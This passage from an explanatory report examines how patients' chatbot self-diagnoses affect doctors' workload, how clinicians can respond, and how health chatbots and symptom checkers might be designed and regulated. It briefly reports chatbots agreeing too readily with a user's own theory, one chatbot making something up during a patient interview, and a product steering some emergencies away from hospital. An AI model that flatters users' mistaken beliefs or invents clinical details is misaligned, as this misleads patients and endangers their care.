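Of the same providers, 77% felt positive about patients' use of AI, and 60% would rather have patients consult AI than Google. These views are compatible with the complaints about extra work, because many patients would have looked up their symptoms anyway. The work chatbots add is the difference between correcting their answers and correcting what patients would have found through a search engine. If chatbots' answers are usually better, chatbots could reduce clinicians' work.

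Physicians' approval also depends on what patients use AI for. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians. Most accepted patients' use of AI for general questions, but nearly half never wanted patients to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results. Seven in ten also saw opportunities for AI to automate tasks that contribute to burnout. Time saved on paperwork could make up for time spent correcting patients' beliefs, but it wouldn't make difficult conversations easier.

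More than one in five patients in Zocdoc's survey had hidden their AI use from a doctor. A belief that a patient hides may add no time to the visit, because the doctor doesn't know to correct it, but the patient may go home unconvinced and come back.

In the Italian study, GPs compared the length of each appointment with what they had expected. Across 122 ratings, they judged the visit to be as long as expected in 84%, shorter in 6.5% and longer in 9.8%. Patients' answers were similar. The checker's suggestions differed from the GP's assessment in about half of cases, so disagreement alone evidently didn't make most visits longer.

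This may be because the patients weren't very attached to the suggestions. They had filled in the questionnaire only a few minutes earlier, because someone asked them to. A person who has questioned a chatbot for a week has had time to become convinced. The GPs also estimated the difference instead of timing it, so they could easily have missed a minute or two.

### A rough calculation

Without timed studies of patients who bring a self-diagnosis, the best available estimate comes from multiplying assumptions. Suppose a doctor sees 30 patients a day and 32% of them have used AI for health, which is KFF's figure for US adults over the past year. The share who need correcting and the minutes each correction takes are guesses.

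| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients a day | 30 | 30 |
| Have used AI for health (32%) | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Share of these who need correcting | a quarter | half |
| Patients to correct | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Minutes for each | 3 | 5 |
| Extra minutes a day | about 7 | 24 |

Over a five-day week, this comes to between 36 minutes and two hours. The lower estimate is a nuisance, while the higher one is equivalent to more than one 15-minute appointment a day.

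The 32% probably makes both estimates too high, because it includes everyone who asked AI about health in the past year, and some of them may have seen the doctor about a different problem. If only 10% of patients had asked AI about the problem that brought them in, the extra time would fall to about 2 minutes a day in the lower case and 7.5 in the higher. The share could be well above 10% in a practice with many young patients, because younger adults use AI more and are more likely to research a problem before a visit.

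An average also doesn't show how the work is distributed over time. A doctor might make two quick corrections on most days, then see one patient who needs 20 minutes in a 15-minute slot, which delays every appointment after it. Doctors probably remember that appointment best when they answer a survey about whether AI adds to their work.

### Do prepared patients save time?

Patients who have used a chatbot may also save the doctor time by describing their symptoms in order or arriving with the basic facts. Nearly eight in ten of Zocdoc's providers said that these patients tend to ask more thoughtful questions. In the older studies reviewed by Farnood and colleagues, some professionals said that patients who had prepared online made consultations more focused and efficient, while others lost time explaining or contradicting what patients had read.

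In the lower estimate, about 7 of the 9.6 patients who had used AI needed no correction. If each of them saved the doctor one minute, that would offset the time spent correcting the others. In the higher estimate, the 4.8 patients who needed no correction would each have to save five minutes, which is unlikely in a short appointment.

Timed studies show that preparation can shorten a visit. In the randomized trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients a chatbot had interviewed beforehand and 4.41 minutes for those it had not. But that chatbot was part of the clinic's own process. A patient who has spent an evening asking a general chatbot about multiple sclerosis may have more to discuss.

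*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, the published plan for two randomized trials, describes earlier research on informed patients as mixed. These patients sometimes lengthen visits slightly by asking more questions, but the questions may be more to the point. The researchers plan to time consultations with patients who have received an AI-simplified version of their medical documents. They don't consider a modest increase in length bad in itself, because longer visits may be better.

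### Why correcting a belief is harder than giving information

A small trial suggests that software can take over some of a doctor's explaining more easily than the work of settling a patient's worries. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* describes 86 patients due to have a CT scan, half randomly assigned to get information about it from a chatbot and half from a doctor. Both groups rated their understanding almost equally, at 8.8 and 8.9 out of 10, but patients who talked to a doctor rated the conversation higher for easing their concerns (8.3 compared with 6.5).

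The chatbot group's later consultation with a doctor was also shorter, at a median of 120 seconds compared with 195. The chatbot saved time on explaining facts but relieved worry less effectively. These patients were preparing for a scan rather than defending a self-diagnosis, so the trial is only indirect evidence about correcting beliefs.

Suppose two patients have the same joint aches after a viral infection. One has no theory about the cause, so the doctor only has to explain the infection and say how long the aches should last. But if a chatbot has convinced the other that it is Lyme disease, the doctor first has to find this out, ask which details led the patient to that conclusion and explain why they don't fit.

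A patient who accepts the correction may still rely on the old idea, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In laboratory experiments, people who learn that the reported cause of an event was wrong often keep using it to explain what happened, though less so if they receive another explanation. A doctor who can say only "it isn't Lyme disease, and we don't know what it is" therefore has a harder task than one who can name the real cause. Vague symptoms, the kind people are likely to take to a chatbot, often leave the doctor unable to name a cause.

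Patients may also arrive feeling certain. In Zocdoc's survey, 88% of patients who had consulted AI felt sure what to do next. Patients often don't say where an idea came from. Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston, told Zocdoc that they tend to attribute what they learned from AI to something else. In the Polish survey, 428 of the 519 people who had used AI before a visit said they hadn't told the doctor, although Wójcik and colleagues couldn't confirm that all of them had gone to the appointment. A doctor who doesn't know the source of an idea has to work out why the patient is unconvinced.

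The work can also continue after the patient leaves. Among the Polish AI users to whom the question applied, two-thirds had asked for extra tests, a second opinion or both. About half of all those who used AI for health had questioned a doctor's diagnosis or recommendations. Some of the requests may have been sensible. But agreeing to a blood test is often quicker than explaining why the patient doesn't need one, so a doctor who is running late has a reason to order it. Someone else then has to take and analyse the sample, and the doctor has to explain the result.

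## How should a clinician respond to a patient's self-diagnosis?

Patients rarely mention using a chatbot unless asked, so most published advice for clinicians starts with asking about it. Emily Kirkpatrick, a clinical lecturer in AI at Adelaide University, can recall only one patient who raised it unprompted, according to *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (August 2026), an article in the Medical Journal of Australia's newsletter, InSight+. That patient had shown ChatGPT photographs of a skin lesion, and it had correctly advised seeing a GP about a biopsy. When Kirkpatrick asks patients directly, they are usually open about their chatbot use.

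When a clinician asks whether a patient has looked up their symptoms, the question should sound routine. *When AI is in the room* (Navarro, 2025) suggests "Have you used AI or looked anything up about this?" *Gen Z, ChatGPT Health, and the 15-minute visit* (Caesar, 2026) compares it to the question about supplements, which doctors ask everyone, so patients have less reason to feel accused.

In *When AI enters your practice*, advice from the Australian medical defence organisation Avant, Baird recommends asking about any self-diagnosis early in the consultation. Letting the patient describe the symptoms first is probably still worthwhile, because someone who has just named a disease may report mainly the symptoms that fit it, and the doctor may start listening for those too.

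### Acknowledge, explore, assess, plan

If a patient has used AI, Kirkpatrick acknowledges the work they have done and asks what they typed and why. She then checks the chatbot's conclusions against the history, the examination and Australian guidelines, and agrees a plan with the patient.

A clinician should first acknowledge the patient's self-diagnosis, without necessarily agreeing with it, because a patient who feels foolish may stop talking. Kirkpatrick tells patients that AI can be a useful starting point, which credits their effort and leaves the diagnosis open. *When Patients Bring AI into the Exam Room*, advice from the American liability insurer Copic, warns that a doctor who starts by explaining false positives and overdiagnosis can sound dismissive even when the explanation is accurate.

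Exploring a patient's self-diagnosis can uncover a fear that the symptoms alone wouldn't explain. Shpiner gives Patient Care Online the example of a patient who worries that every headache is brain cancer because their father died young. Facts about tension headaches may not reassure that patient until the doctor has talked with them about their father.

Navarro, a trained GP who also led the experiments on chatbots' answer formats, told InSight+ that patients should bring the conversation to look at with their doctor. The doctor can then see what the patient left out, whether they asked a leading question, and how likely the chatbot rated each disease. A patient who remembers that "it said multiple sclerosis" may find on rereading that it rated a trapped nerve as much more likely. A week of messages is too much to read in one appointment, but the first message and the answer that frightened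 the patient may be enough to show where things went wrong.

The clinician has to genuinely assess the self-diagnosis, because the chatbot may be right. Navarro mentions an American mother who used ChatGPT to help identify her child's tethered cord syndrome, a spinal cord disorder that doctors had missed. Shpiner sees nothing wrong with a doctor admitting that the chatbot's idea is new to them and promising to look into it.

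Several of the guides also tell doctors to explain what a chatbot can't do. It still can't examine anyone, but Copic also suggests saying that AI tools lack access to the patient's history and test results, which is no longer always true. Some Americans have connected their medical records to ChatGPT, and they will know that the doctor's claim is wrong.

A clinician can also spend so long explaining AI's limits that they neglect to discuss the illness. In Caesar's sample conversation, the patient says that ChatGPT Health suggested a particular disease. The doctor explains at length how a physician differs from software, but never asks why the patient finds the disease plausible or says whether the patient might have it.

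### When the patient asks for a test

Doctors should expect requests for tests, because chatbots can recommend them freely. *Directional AI Advice* reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients at a large Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. When the chatbot discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time, but it attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics.

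The patients' care shifted in the same direction. Across more than 10,000 visits, offering patients the chatbot raised the share of visits with a test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%, and lowered the share ending in a prescription by 4.6 points, from 87%. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it. Among those who did, the researchers estimate that testing rose by 16 points and prescribing fell by 27.

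In *Clinical Decision-Making of Artificial Intelligence vs Medical Professionals in Patients With Syncope*, GPT-4o and 18 medical professionals read 55 referral letters about patients with suspected fainting. GPT-4o suggested a tilt-table test for 80% of the patients. In this test, staff strap the patient to a table and tilt it upright while monitoring their pulse and blood pressure. The professionals more often suggested steps a doctor could take before referral, such as taking a fuller history and recording the heart's electrical activity with an electrocardiogram (ECG).

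GPT-4o is an old model, but its preference for tilt-table testing shows why a doctor might need to decline the test. According to I.M. Matters (2025), an American College of Physicians publication, the test can help some patients with repeated fainting and an uncertain diagnosis. British practitioners in *Practitioners’ views on the measurement and management of postural hypotension* rarely referred patients for it. They more often adjusted patients' medicines or advised them to drink enough and stand up slowly.

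#### Three replies to the same request

Suppose that for three weeks a 35-year-old teacher has felt dizzy when she stands up. A chatbot recommended a tilt-table test, and she asks her doctor for one.

The doctor could tell the patient that she doesn't need the test and should stay off the internet. The doctor may be right about the test, but the patient still has no explanation for her dizziness. The doctor also never learns that she has been taking leftover prescription water tablets, which can lower blood pressure. She keeps taking them and looks for another doctor who will order the test.

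If the doctor agrees to the test straight away, the patient goes home satisfied but keeps taking the tablets during the weeks she waits for it. The test may then detect a fall in blood pressure that the tablets caused, and she could be diagnosed with a disorder she doesn't have.

A doctor who asks to see the conversation notices that it doesn't mention any medicines, and asks whether the patient takes any. The patient says she started the tablets a month ago for bloating. The doctor checks for warning signs such as fainting during exercise, does an ECG, and measures her blood pressure lying down and standing, which shows that it drops when she stands. The tablets are the likely cause, so the doctor advises her to stop them and arranges to check her again.

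When questions don't reveal another explanation, Copic recommends that the doctor say the test has its uses and that it was reasonable to ask, then explain why it isn't the right step now. According to Copic, many liability claims arise because a doctor failed to explain the timing, not because they refused outright. Copic credits much of its advice to a 2025 essay in *JAMA* by Kumara Raja Sundar.

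Patients accept a refusal more easily when it comes with a plan. Shpiner suggests telling a patient with a tension headache what the treatment will be and offering a scan in a month if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. The doctor should say what would suggest a wrong diagnosis, such as worsening headaches. Otherwise, the patient may expect a scan in a month whatever happens.

Explaining why the patient's idea doesn't fit also helps. In *Describing the factors that influence the process of making a shared-agenda*, a study of Japanese family physicians, a patient with diarrhoea asked whether an unknown fungus might be responsible. The doctor explained why a fungus alone wouldn't cause the symptoms and suggested changes to the patient's diet.

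### Finding out what the patient has taken

A doctor who asks only "What medicines are you on?" could easily miss the teacher's water tablets. The man with bromide poisoning may have been sincere when he denied taking anything, because few people would list a salt substitute as a medicine or supplement.

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) notes that people may respond to a chatbot's advice by trying over-the-counter drugs, supplements, leftover prescriptions, dietary changes or physical manoeuvres. A doctor can therefore ask what the patient has started, stopped or changed since they first looked up the symptoms, then ask about each of these categories and anything they bought online.

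For each product, the doctor needs to know the dose, how often the patient takes it and when they started. Looking at the packets can reveal that two brands contain the same drug. Patients may be reluctant to admit that they have stopped a prescribed medicine, so it helps to say that many people do this before asking whether they have.

The doctor should also ask who or what suggested the dose. If it came from a chatbot, the same mistake may affect the patient's other medicines.

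### What to say before the patient goes home

Safety-netting means telling a patient which changes should make them seek care, how soon and where. This is especially important for patients who use a chatbot, because they may well consult it again that evening.

In *Your Patient Already Asked ChatGPT* (St Emlyn's, December 2025), Stevan Bruijns, who works in emergency medicine, describes one such patient. The man had chest pain, and ChatGPT had convinced him that he was having a heart attack. His ECG was inconclusive, a blood test for heart damage was negative, and his doctors concluded that the pain wasn't coming from his heart. He still wanted to know why ChatGPT had been so certain.

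Bruijns recommends openly acknowledging that such a patient isn't reassured. The doctor can say that a heart attack is very unlikely given the results, explain what is more likely, and describe what would change that judgement. The patient should also know what to watch for at home.

The instructions need to be specific. The doctor could tell the teacher to phone the practice if she is still dizzy a week after stopping the tablets, and to call an ambulance if she faints during exercise or develops chest pain, even if a chatbot tells her to wait. If the doctor says only "come back if it gets worse", she has to decide what counts as worse and may ask the chatbot.

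Reviewing every new chatbot conversation could make things worse for a patient who compulsively seeks reassurance, because the doctor's answers may reinforce the habit just as the chatbot's do. For this patient, it may be better to agree in advance which symptoms need a call than to discuss each new fear as it arises.

### Guidance from professional bodies

British professional bodies have concentrated on doctors' own use of AI. In May 2025, Medical Protection (2025), a British medical defence organisation, listed the ten main themes in GPs' questions about AI over the previous year. They included liability, data protection and transcription tools, but not patients' self-diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (RCGP, 2026) sets out the position of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and lists guidance from other British bodies, but none of the listed titles is about patients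 who arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis.

Australian and American organisations offer more direct advice on the consultation. In May 2026, Baird advised doctors to explain their reasoning whether or not they agree with the chatbot, and to record what it suggested and how they responded. Copic gave similar advice in its newsletter for the second quarter of 2026, and added that doctors should keep their notes neutral by writing, for example, that the patient "inquired about" a test rather than "insists" on one.

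Both organisations have an interest in protecting doctors from claims, and Baird says the record will help if the clinical picture later changes. It can also help patients, because the next doctor can see that someone considered the patient's idea and why they rejected it.

Doctors disagree about whether to use a chatbot during the appointment. In *ChatGPT Health* (Liotta, January 2026), Michael Wright, president of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, suggests that GPs might help patients get more relevant answers from the chatbot. David Adam, a member of the college's technology committee, is much warier of the product and says doctors can't take the people behind ChatGPT at their word.

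Bruijns also sees a risk in asking a patient to type normal test results into the chat, because the reply might reassure them but could also hedge or raise a new worry. Using a chatbot to explain a diagnosis that doctor and patient agree on is probably safer than using it to settle a disagreement.

Advice to patients can be hard to reconcile with how they use chatbots. In a March handout, the American Medical Association tells people who are sick or hurt not to rely on AI (AMA, 2026). O'Reilly's *5 prompts to help patients get the most out of AI chatbots*, written for the same association, also warns against using chatbots for diagnosis, but one of its suggested prompts asks for common causes of the patient's symptoms and the details that would narrow them down. A patient who uses that prompt will probably arrive at the appointment with a possible diagnosis.

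In a March 2026 post on an *American Family Physician* blog, Lin describes brainstorming possible causes as a low-stakes use of chatbots. This is Lin's own view, not the policy of the American Academy of Family Physicians.

### Does the advice work?

The four steps are based mainly on clinicians' experience. InSight+, Baird and Copic cite no trial that compared ways of responding to a self-diagnosis. TechTarget's *How docs can manage patients consulting AI medical advice* reports on a literature review in *The Laryngoscope* that recommends "empathy first, knowledge second", a sequence close to Kirkpatrick's. The experts' agreement makes the advice more credible, but they could all be relying on the same assumptions.

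In research cited by St Emlyn's, discouraging patients who had looked things up online was largely ineffective, while examining the information with them encouraged them to express concerns and ask questions. This supports exploring a patient's self-diagnosis, but a patient who talks more freely may still leave with the wrong belief.

The evidence for related skills is stronger. Randomized trials have found that doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics for coughs and similar infections after training in exploring patients' worries and expectations. But a doctor can withhold an antibiotic without changing the patient's mind, so these trials are only indirect evidence about correcting beliefs.

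*Directional AI Advice* suggests that being open to patients' input has risks as well as benefits. The fall in prescriptions and the rise in testing were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open in this way, and largely absent among those who emphasised their own authority. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to these styles, so other differences between the doctors may explain the result. They also couldn't tell how many of the extra tests were useful or how many of the prescriptions not written were needed. Still, a doctor who listens to a patient's self-diagnosis needs to make their own assessment before ordering what the chatbot recommended.

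### Making it fit a short appointment

Many doctors will object that they don't have time for this. Bruijns has about ten minutes per patient and a full waiting room. If each correction takes three to five minutes, as in the rough estimate above, a doctor can't go through all four steps with everyone who has used AI.

Asking patients about their AI use takes only a few seconds, and many won't need a correction. The doctor can save the longer conversation for beliefs that would change what a patient does, such as stopping a medicine or refusing an operation. If the disagreement isn't urgent, it can wait for another visit. Amandeep Hansra, a Sydney GP, arranged a follow-up appointment after a patient called to complain that ChatGPT had recommended a different treatment, according to AusDoc's *When your patient trusts the AI but not you*. This gives the doctor more time with the patient but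 requires another appointment.

Shpiner argues that an extra ten minutes spent on a patient's fear of cancer can prevent a referral and a scan. That is plausible, but the interview gives no figures to support it.

Some prepared patients make better use of an appointment. In *AI-informed patients*, Tan (2026) describes a woman who had discussed her knee scan with ChatGPT and arrived with specific questions about surgery. She and Tan could spend the visit on her options and her return to sport. However, the scan had already shown what was wrong, so Tan didn't have to correct a mistaken self-diagnosis.

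When time is short, asking about medicines and explaining when to get help should take priority over changing the patient's mind. The teacher can go home still believing she needs a tilt-table test, as long as she has stopped taking the water tablets and knows when to get help.

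## What can designers and regulators change?

Designers of symptom checkers and health chatbots have to decide how likely a serious illness must be before the tool tells someone to get care. If they lower this threshold, fewer ill people stay at home, but more healthy people make needless visits.

### Where to set the threshold

Let C_f be the cost of a needless visit and C_m the cost of missing a serious illness, counting money, time, worry and physical harm. If the chance of serious illness is p, sending the person to a doctor has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f, because the visit is needless whenever the person is well. Leaving them at home has an expected cost of p × C_m. The tool should advise care when staying at home has the higher expected cost, which is when

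p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a designer counts a missed illness as 50 times as bad as a needless visit, the symptom checker should advise a visit once the chance of illness reaches 1/51, or about 2%. Among people exactly at that threshold, the designer accepts roughly 50 needless visits to catch one more illness.

Medical evidence alone can't settle whether 50 is the right number. Missing meningitis does far more harm than missing a sinus infection, and a night in the emergency department is a greater burden than a call to a pharmacist, so a tool needs several thresholds. The formula also holds only if people follow the advice and the doctor finds the illness.

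Suppose 10,000 people ask about chest pain and 100 of them are seriously ill (these numbers are invented). The tool can sort all 10,000 into four groups based on what they type.

| Group | People | Seriously ill | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Second | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Third | 2,800 | 21 | 0.75% |
| Lowest risk | 6,000 | 9 | 0.15% |

With a threshold of 2%, the tool sends the top two groups to a doctor. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% adds the third group. This catches 21 more illnesses but causes 2,779 more needless visits, about 132 for each extra illness caught.

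The designer could instead keep the 2% threshold and have the tool ask the third group another question, such as whether the pain comes on with exertion. Suppose 18 of the 21 ill people answer yes, along with 282 of the 2,779 who are well. The risk among those who answer yes is 6%, so the tool refers them to a doctor and advises the others to stay at home.

| Rule | Illnesses caught | Illnesses missed | Needless visits |
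|---|---|---|---|
| 2% threshold | 70 | 30 | 1,130 |
| 0.5% threshold | 91 | 9 | 3,909 |
| 2% threshold and one more question | 88 | 12 | 1,412 |

Asking the question catches almost as many illnesses as using the lower threshold, with little more than a third of the needless visits. Without new information, a designer can reduce missed illnesses only by increasing needless visits, and vice versa.

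In its January test, ChatGPT Health wrongly sent people with minor problems to a doctor and kept some emergencies away from hospital. A lower threshold for recommending care would have caught more of the emergencies but led to more unnecessary doctor's visits. OpenEvidence missed fewer of the same emergencies but was slightly more likely to send people with minor problems to a doctor. Lin concludes that chatbots need to get much better at asking for information that patients may not realise is relevant.

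### Asking before answering

Google's SymptomAI study already provides good evidence for this proposal, because its interviewing chatbots were more accurate than the one that let users lead.

Asking more questions doesn't always improve a chatbot's diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues examined how the possible diagnoses changed during patients' conversations with AMIE, Google's interviewing chatbot. Conversations that ended with the right diagnosis tended to be heading towards it from the first exchange, and improved with further questions. The others didn't improve, although the model's confidence rose in both groups. The researchers compare this to a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early. A chatbot that chooses its own questions may keep asking about the wrong illness.

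A fixed set of questions guards against that. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's family medical guide. Each flowchart covers a complaint such as abdominal pain and uses yes-or-no questions to reach a recommendation, such as self-care or emergency evaluation.

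The TriageMD system divides the work between three components, which its developers call agents. One picks the flowchart that best matches the person's age, sex and opening complaint. Another classifies each reply as yes, no or too unclear to use. The third rephrases the flowchart's next question in conversational language. A headache flowchart that always includes a question about how the pain began would have caught the detail missing from the first Oxford participant's message about a terrible headache.

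The team tested the steps separately, using text that language models wrote while playing patients. TriageMD picked the right flowchart for 84.66% of 2,000 opening complaints. A simpler search that ranked flowcharts by similarity to the complaint placed the right one in its top three 95.29% of the time. Mistakes often involved symptoms that occur together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath.

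For the second step, the team generated 37,200 replies to the flowcharts' questions, and TriageMD handled 99.10% of them acceptably. Repeating the question counted as acceptable, and TriageMD usually did this when a reply was vague. It confidently took the wrong branch after 1.89% of short, clear replies.

Small errors add up over a conversation. If a flowchart has eight questions and the system mishandles 0.9% of replies, about 93% of users who start on the right flowchart will finish it without a mistake. Only about 85% start on the right one, so roughly 79% of all users would finish the right flowchart without a mistake. Some of the others would still get suitable advice, because different flowcharts can lead to the same recommendation.

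Real users might get worse results, because language models wrote the opening complaints from descriptions of the flowcharts. Accuracy also varied with the wording, as TriageMD chose the right flowchart for 90.6% of the complaints GPT-4o wrote and 79.6% of those a Gemini model wrote. Liu and colleagues suggest that a finished product would show users the best match and three other possible flowcharts. Users would then make part of the choice themselves, though they may not know which symptom matters most.

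The approach also makes errors easier to correct, an advantage that the accuracy figures don't measure. A doctor can read a flowchart, see which question led to bad advice and fix that question, whereas nobody can correct a language model's knowledge of chest pain so directly.

### The Boston clinic study

The fullest test of an interviewing chatbot with real patients is the AMIE study in Boston, which ran from April to November 2025 and appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026.

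AMIE's underlying model had no additional medical training. The team switched to a faster version of Gemini after 50 conversations because replies were slow. AMIE based its questions on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. It then tried to distinguish between those diagnoses before presenting any to the patient, who could ask about them before finishing.

Of the 114 patients who started the conversation, 100 finished it, and 98 of those attended their appointments up to five days later. Two of the 14 who didn't finish had booked their appointments for something else, but had to stop because their real concerns were a pregnancy and a mental health problem, which the study excluded. People with such concerns would also use a public chatbot, which couldn't depend on a clinic's booking system to exclude them.

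#### Safety

The physician watching each conversation had to stop it if there was an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, if it seriously distressed the patient or might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, but with a sample that small, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%.

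The preprint, an early version of the paper, describes three occasions when the physicians stepped in. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

The published counts are higher. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the chatbot made something up in one conversation, and five others needed additional clinical information. A doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious. That patient had a physician on the call and an appointment within days, but someone using a chatbot alone at night might have neither.

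#### Accuracy

Three physicians reviewed the patients' records eight weeks after the appointments to establish the final diagnoses. AMIE's first suggestion was right in 56% of cases. It needed lists of up to seven conditions to include the right diagnosis in 90% of cases.

No test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so their diagnosis depended on a clinician's judgement. Many of those clinicians had seen AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. AMIE was slightly less accurate for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, although the difference wasn't significant.

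Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The clinicians could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's conversation, so the result doesn't show how either would do with the same information.

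#### Effects on the visit

Clinicians received a transcript and a summary before the appointment. They returned 60 questionnaires, but in 16 cases they hadn't had a chance to read the material. In the other 44, they found it helpful 33 times and somewhat unhelpful four times. They thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of cases.

In interviews, clinicians said they spent less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them and discussing treatment. They contrasted patients who had used the system with others who arrived with scattered information from the internet. But some found the system inefficient because they had to review the same patient twice when a transcript arrived outside their usual preparation time.

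Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the conversation, but fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Trust was lower than in Google's earlier tests with actors, which is a good reason to test products on real patients before release, as the Oxford team recommended.

Google announced the publication under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The interviews support that possibility, but the study had no comparison group, everyone knew a doctor was watching, and Google's parent company paid for it. The researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", Hits Radio reports. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told the station that the study can't show how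 safe the approach would be without a doctor's supervision.

A practice that hopes to save doctors' time also can't have a doctor watch every conversation. A larger trial could give some patients the chatbot without a live observer, have doctors review the transcripts soon afterwards, and compare those patients with others who receive ordinary care.

### Giving likelihoods and common causes first

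A chatbot could reduce needless alarm by starting with the most common explanation and saying how unlikely the frightening ones are. Telling someone that "about one in 1,000 people with a headache like yours has a tumour" is more informative than listing a tumour as the fourth possible cause.

In the Boston results, extending AMIE's list from three diagnoses to seven included the right answer for 15 more patients. It also added up to four suggestions for each of the 98 patients, or as many as 392 in total, nearly all of them wrong. A clinician can use a long list as a reminder of what to check, but a patient may see only more diseases to fear. A designer could give the clinician the full list and show the patient a shorter one, along with the warning signs that would call for urgent care.

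The likelihoods have to come from a reliable source. AMIE's confidence didn't predict whether it was right, so a percentage based on a model's confidence could be precise but misleading. Figures from studies of patients with the same symptom would be safer, although such studies don't exist for every combination of age, symptom and medical history.

Naheed Ali, a physician quoted by Tanatarova, advises people to ask a chatbot for a range of possible causes, the warning signs and its sources. This is sensible advice, but a frightened person may forget to follow it. Developers could make the chatbot include all three by default.

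### Resisting the user's theory

Someone who asks "Is this Lyme disease?" gives the chatbot a theory along with the symptoms, and the chatbot may agree too readily. A developer could have the chatbot list possible causes from the symptoms alone before it considers the user's theory. It could then explain what fits the theory, what doesn't, and which missing fact would help decide.

In the drug-name experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o rejected mistaken requests far more often when the prompt allowed it to refuse and told it to recall the facts. Developers can build such instructions into a product so that users don't have to supply them. How well this would work for a mistaken self-diagnosis is uncertain, because the facts are rarely as clear as whether two names refer to the same drug.

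The Boston study is little help here because, as Brodeur and colleagues note, patients who knew a doctor was watching were probably less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. A person who has spent a week convinced of a diagnosis would be a harder test for AMIE.

A chatbot that always disagrees would also be a poor adviser, because some users are right. A fair test would include users with correct beliefs as well as users with mistaken ones, and count how often the chatbot talks each group out of them.

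### Requests to change a dose

Ali also tells people never to change, stop or double a medicine on a chatbot's advice without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor. Developers could apply the same rule, for example by having the chatbot decline to write a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug. The lawsuits against OpenAI give them a strong reason to consider doing so.

Only refusing to answer has risks, because someone who has already decided to stop a medicine may do so all at once. A better reply would explain why stopping suddenly is dangerous, ask whether the person has already missed any doses, and direct them to whoever can help soonest.

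The chatbot should still answer many questions about medicines. A rule that blocked every question about doses would also block the warning that two cold remedies both contain paracetamol.

### A summary for the clinician

Many patients don't tell their doctor that they have used a chatbot, and those who do may remember only its most frightening suggestion. A one-page summary of the conversation could help with both problems if the patient agreed to share it. It should include the symptoms in the patient's own words, when they began, any medicines started or stopped, and what the chatbot suggested.

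The Boston questionnaires suggest that clinicians find such summaries useful when they have time to read them. Consultations were also shorter in the trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialists. However, the physicians who supervised AMIE warned that a doctor who reads the chatbot's diagnosis first may fixate on it. Putting the patient's account at the top and the suggested diagnoses at the end might reduce that risk.

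### Do disclaimers change behaviour?

Disclaimers are much cheaper than any of these changes. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, calls for disclaimers and publicity campaigns while better tools and regulation are developed. It cites no evidence that disclaimers or campaigns change what people do.

AMIE's diagnoses came with warnings that they were only possibilities, and two of the 100 patients missed their appointment afterwards, one because the symptoms had gone and the other because she was outside Massachusetts, where the law didn't allow the video visit. This is slight evidence that such warnings help keep people going to the doctor. But these patients had already booked, and a doctor spoke to each of them straight after the conversation, so they would probably have gone without the warnings.

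A standard warning probably does little. A chatbot that tells everyone to consult a professional gives the same message to a person with a cold and a person with a blood clot, so neither learns how urgent their problem is. People who see the warning under every answer may also stop reading it. With a more specific instruction, such as "Go to the emergency department now if you become short of breath", the user knows what to do and when.

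A company could test whether disclaimers work by showing them to randomly chosen users and later asking all users whether they had sought care or changed a medicine. Asking only whether people noticed the disclaimer would not show whether it affected what they did.

### Which medical-device rules apply?

Medical device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom depends largely on a product's intended purpose. Software intended to diagnose illness can be a medical device, and the company that offers it may then have to show that it is safe, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. A general chatbot can answer the same question about chest pain that a symptom checker would, even if diagnosis is not its stated purpose.

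*The risks of AI-generated health advice* reports that, as of March 2026, regulators typically treat purpose-built health tools as medical devices, while general-purpose products such as ChatGPT fall outside the traditional rules. OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment may therefore affect the company's legal position more than its users' behaviour. Regulators can also consider how a company advertises a product, so a disclaimer doesn't necessarily exempt it from the device rules.

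The US, the EU and Great Britain have treated symptom checkers differently. In guidance from 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose not to enforce device requirements for software that uses a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a clinician. The EU's stricter 2017 device regulation places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least the second-lowest risk class, so an independent body must generally assess it before sale. Great Britain's 2002 regulations are based on older EU law, under which many companies could place diagnostic software in the lowest class and certify it themselves.

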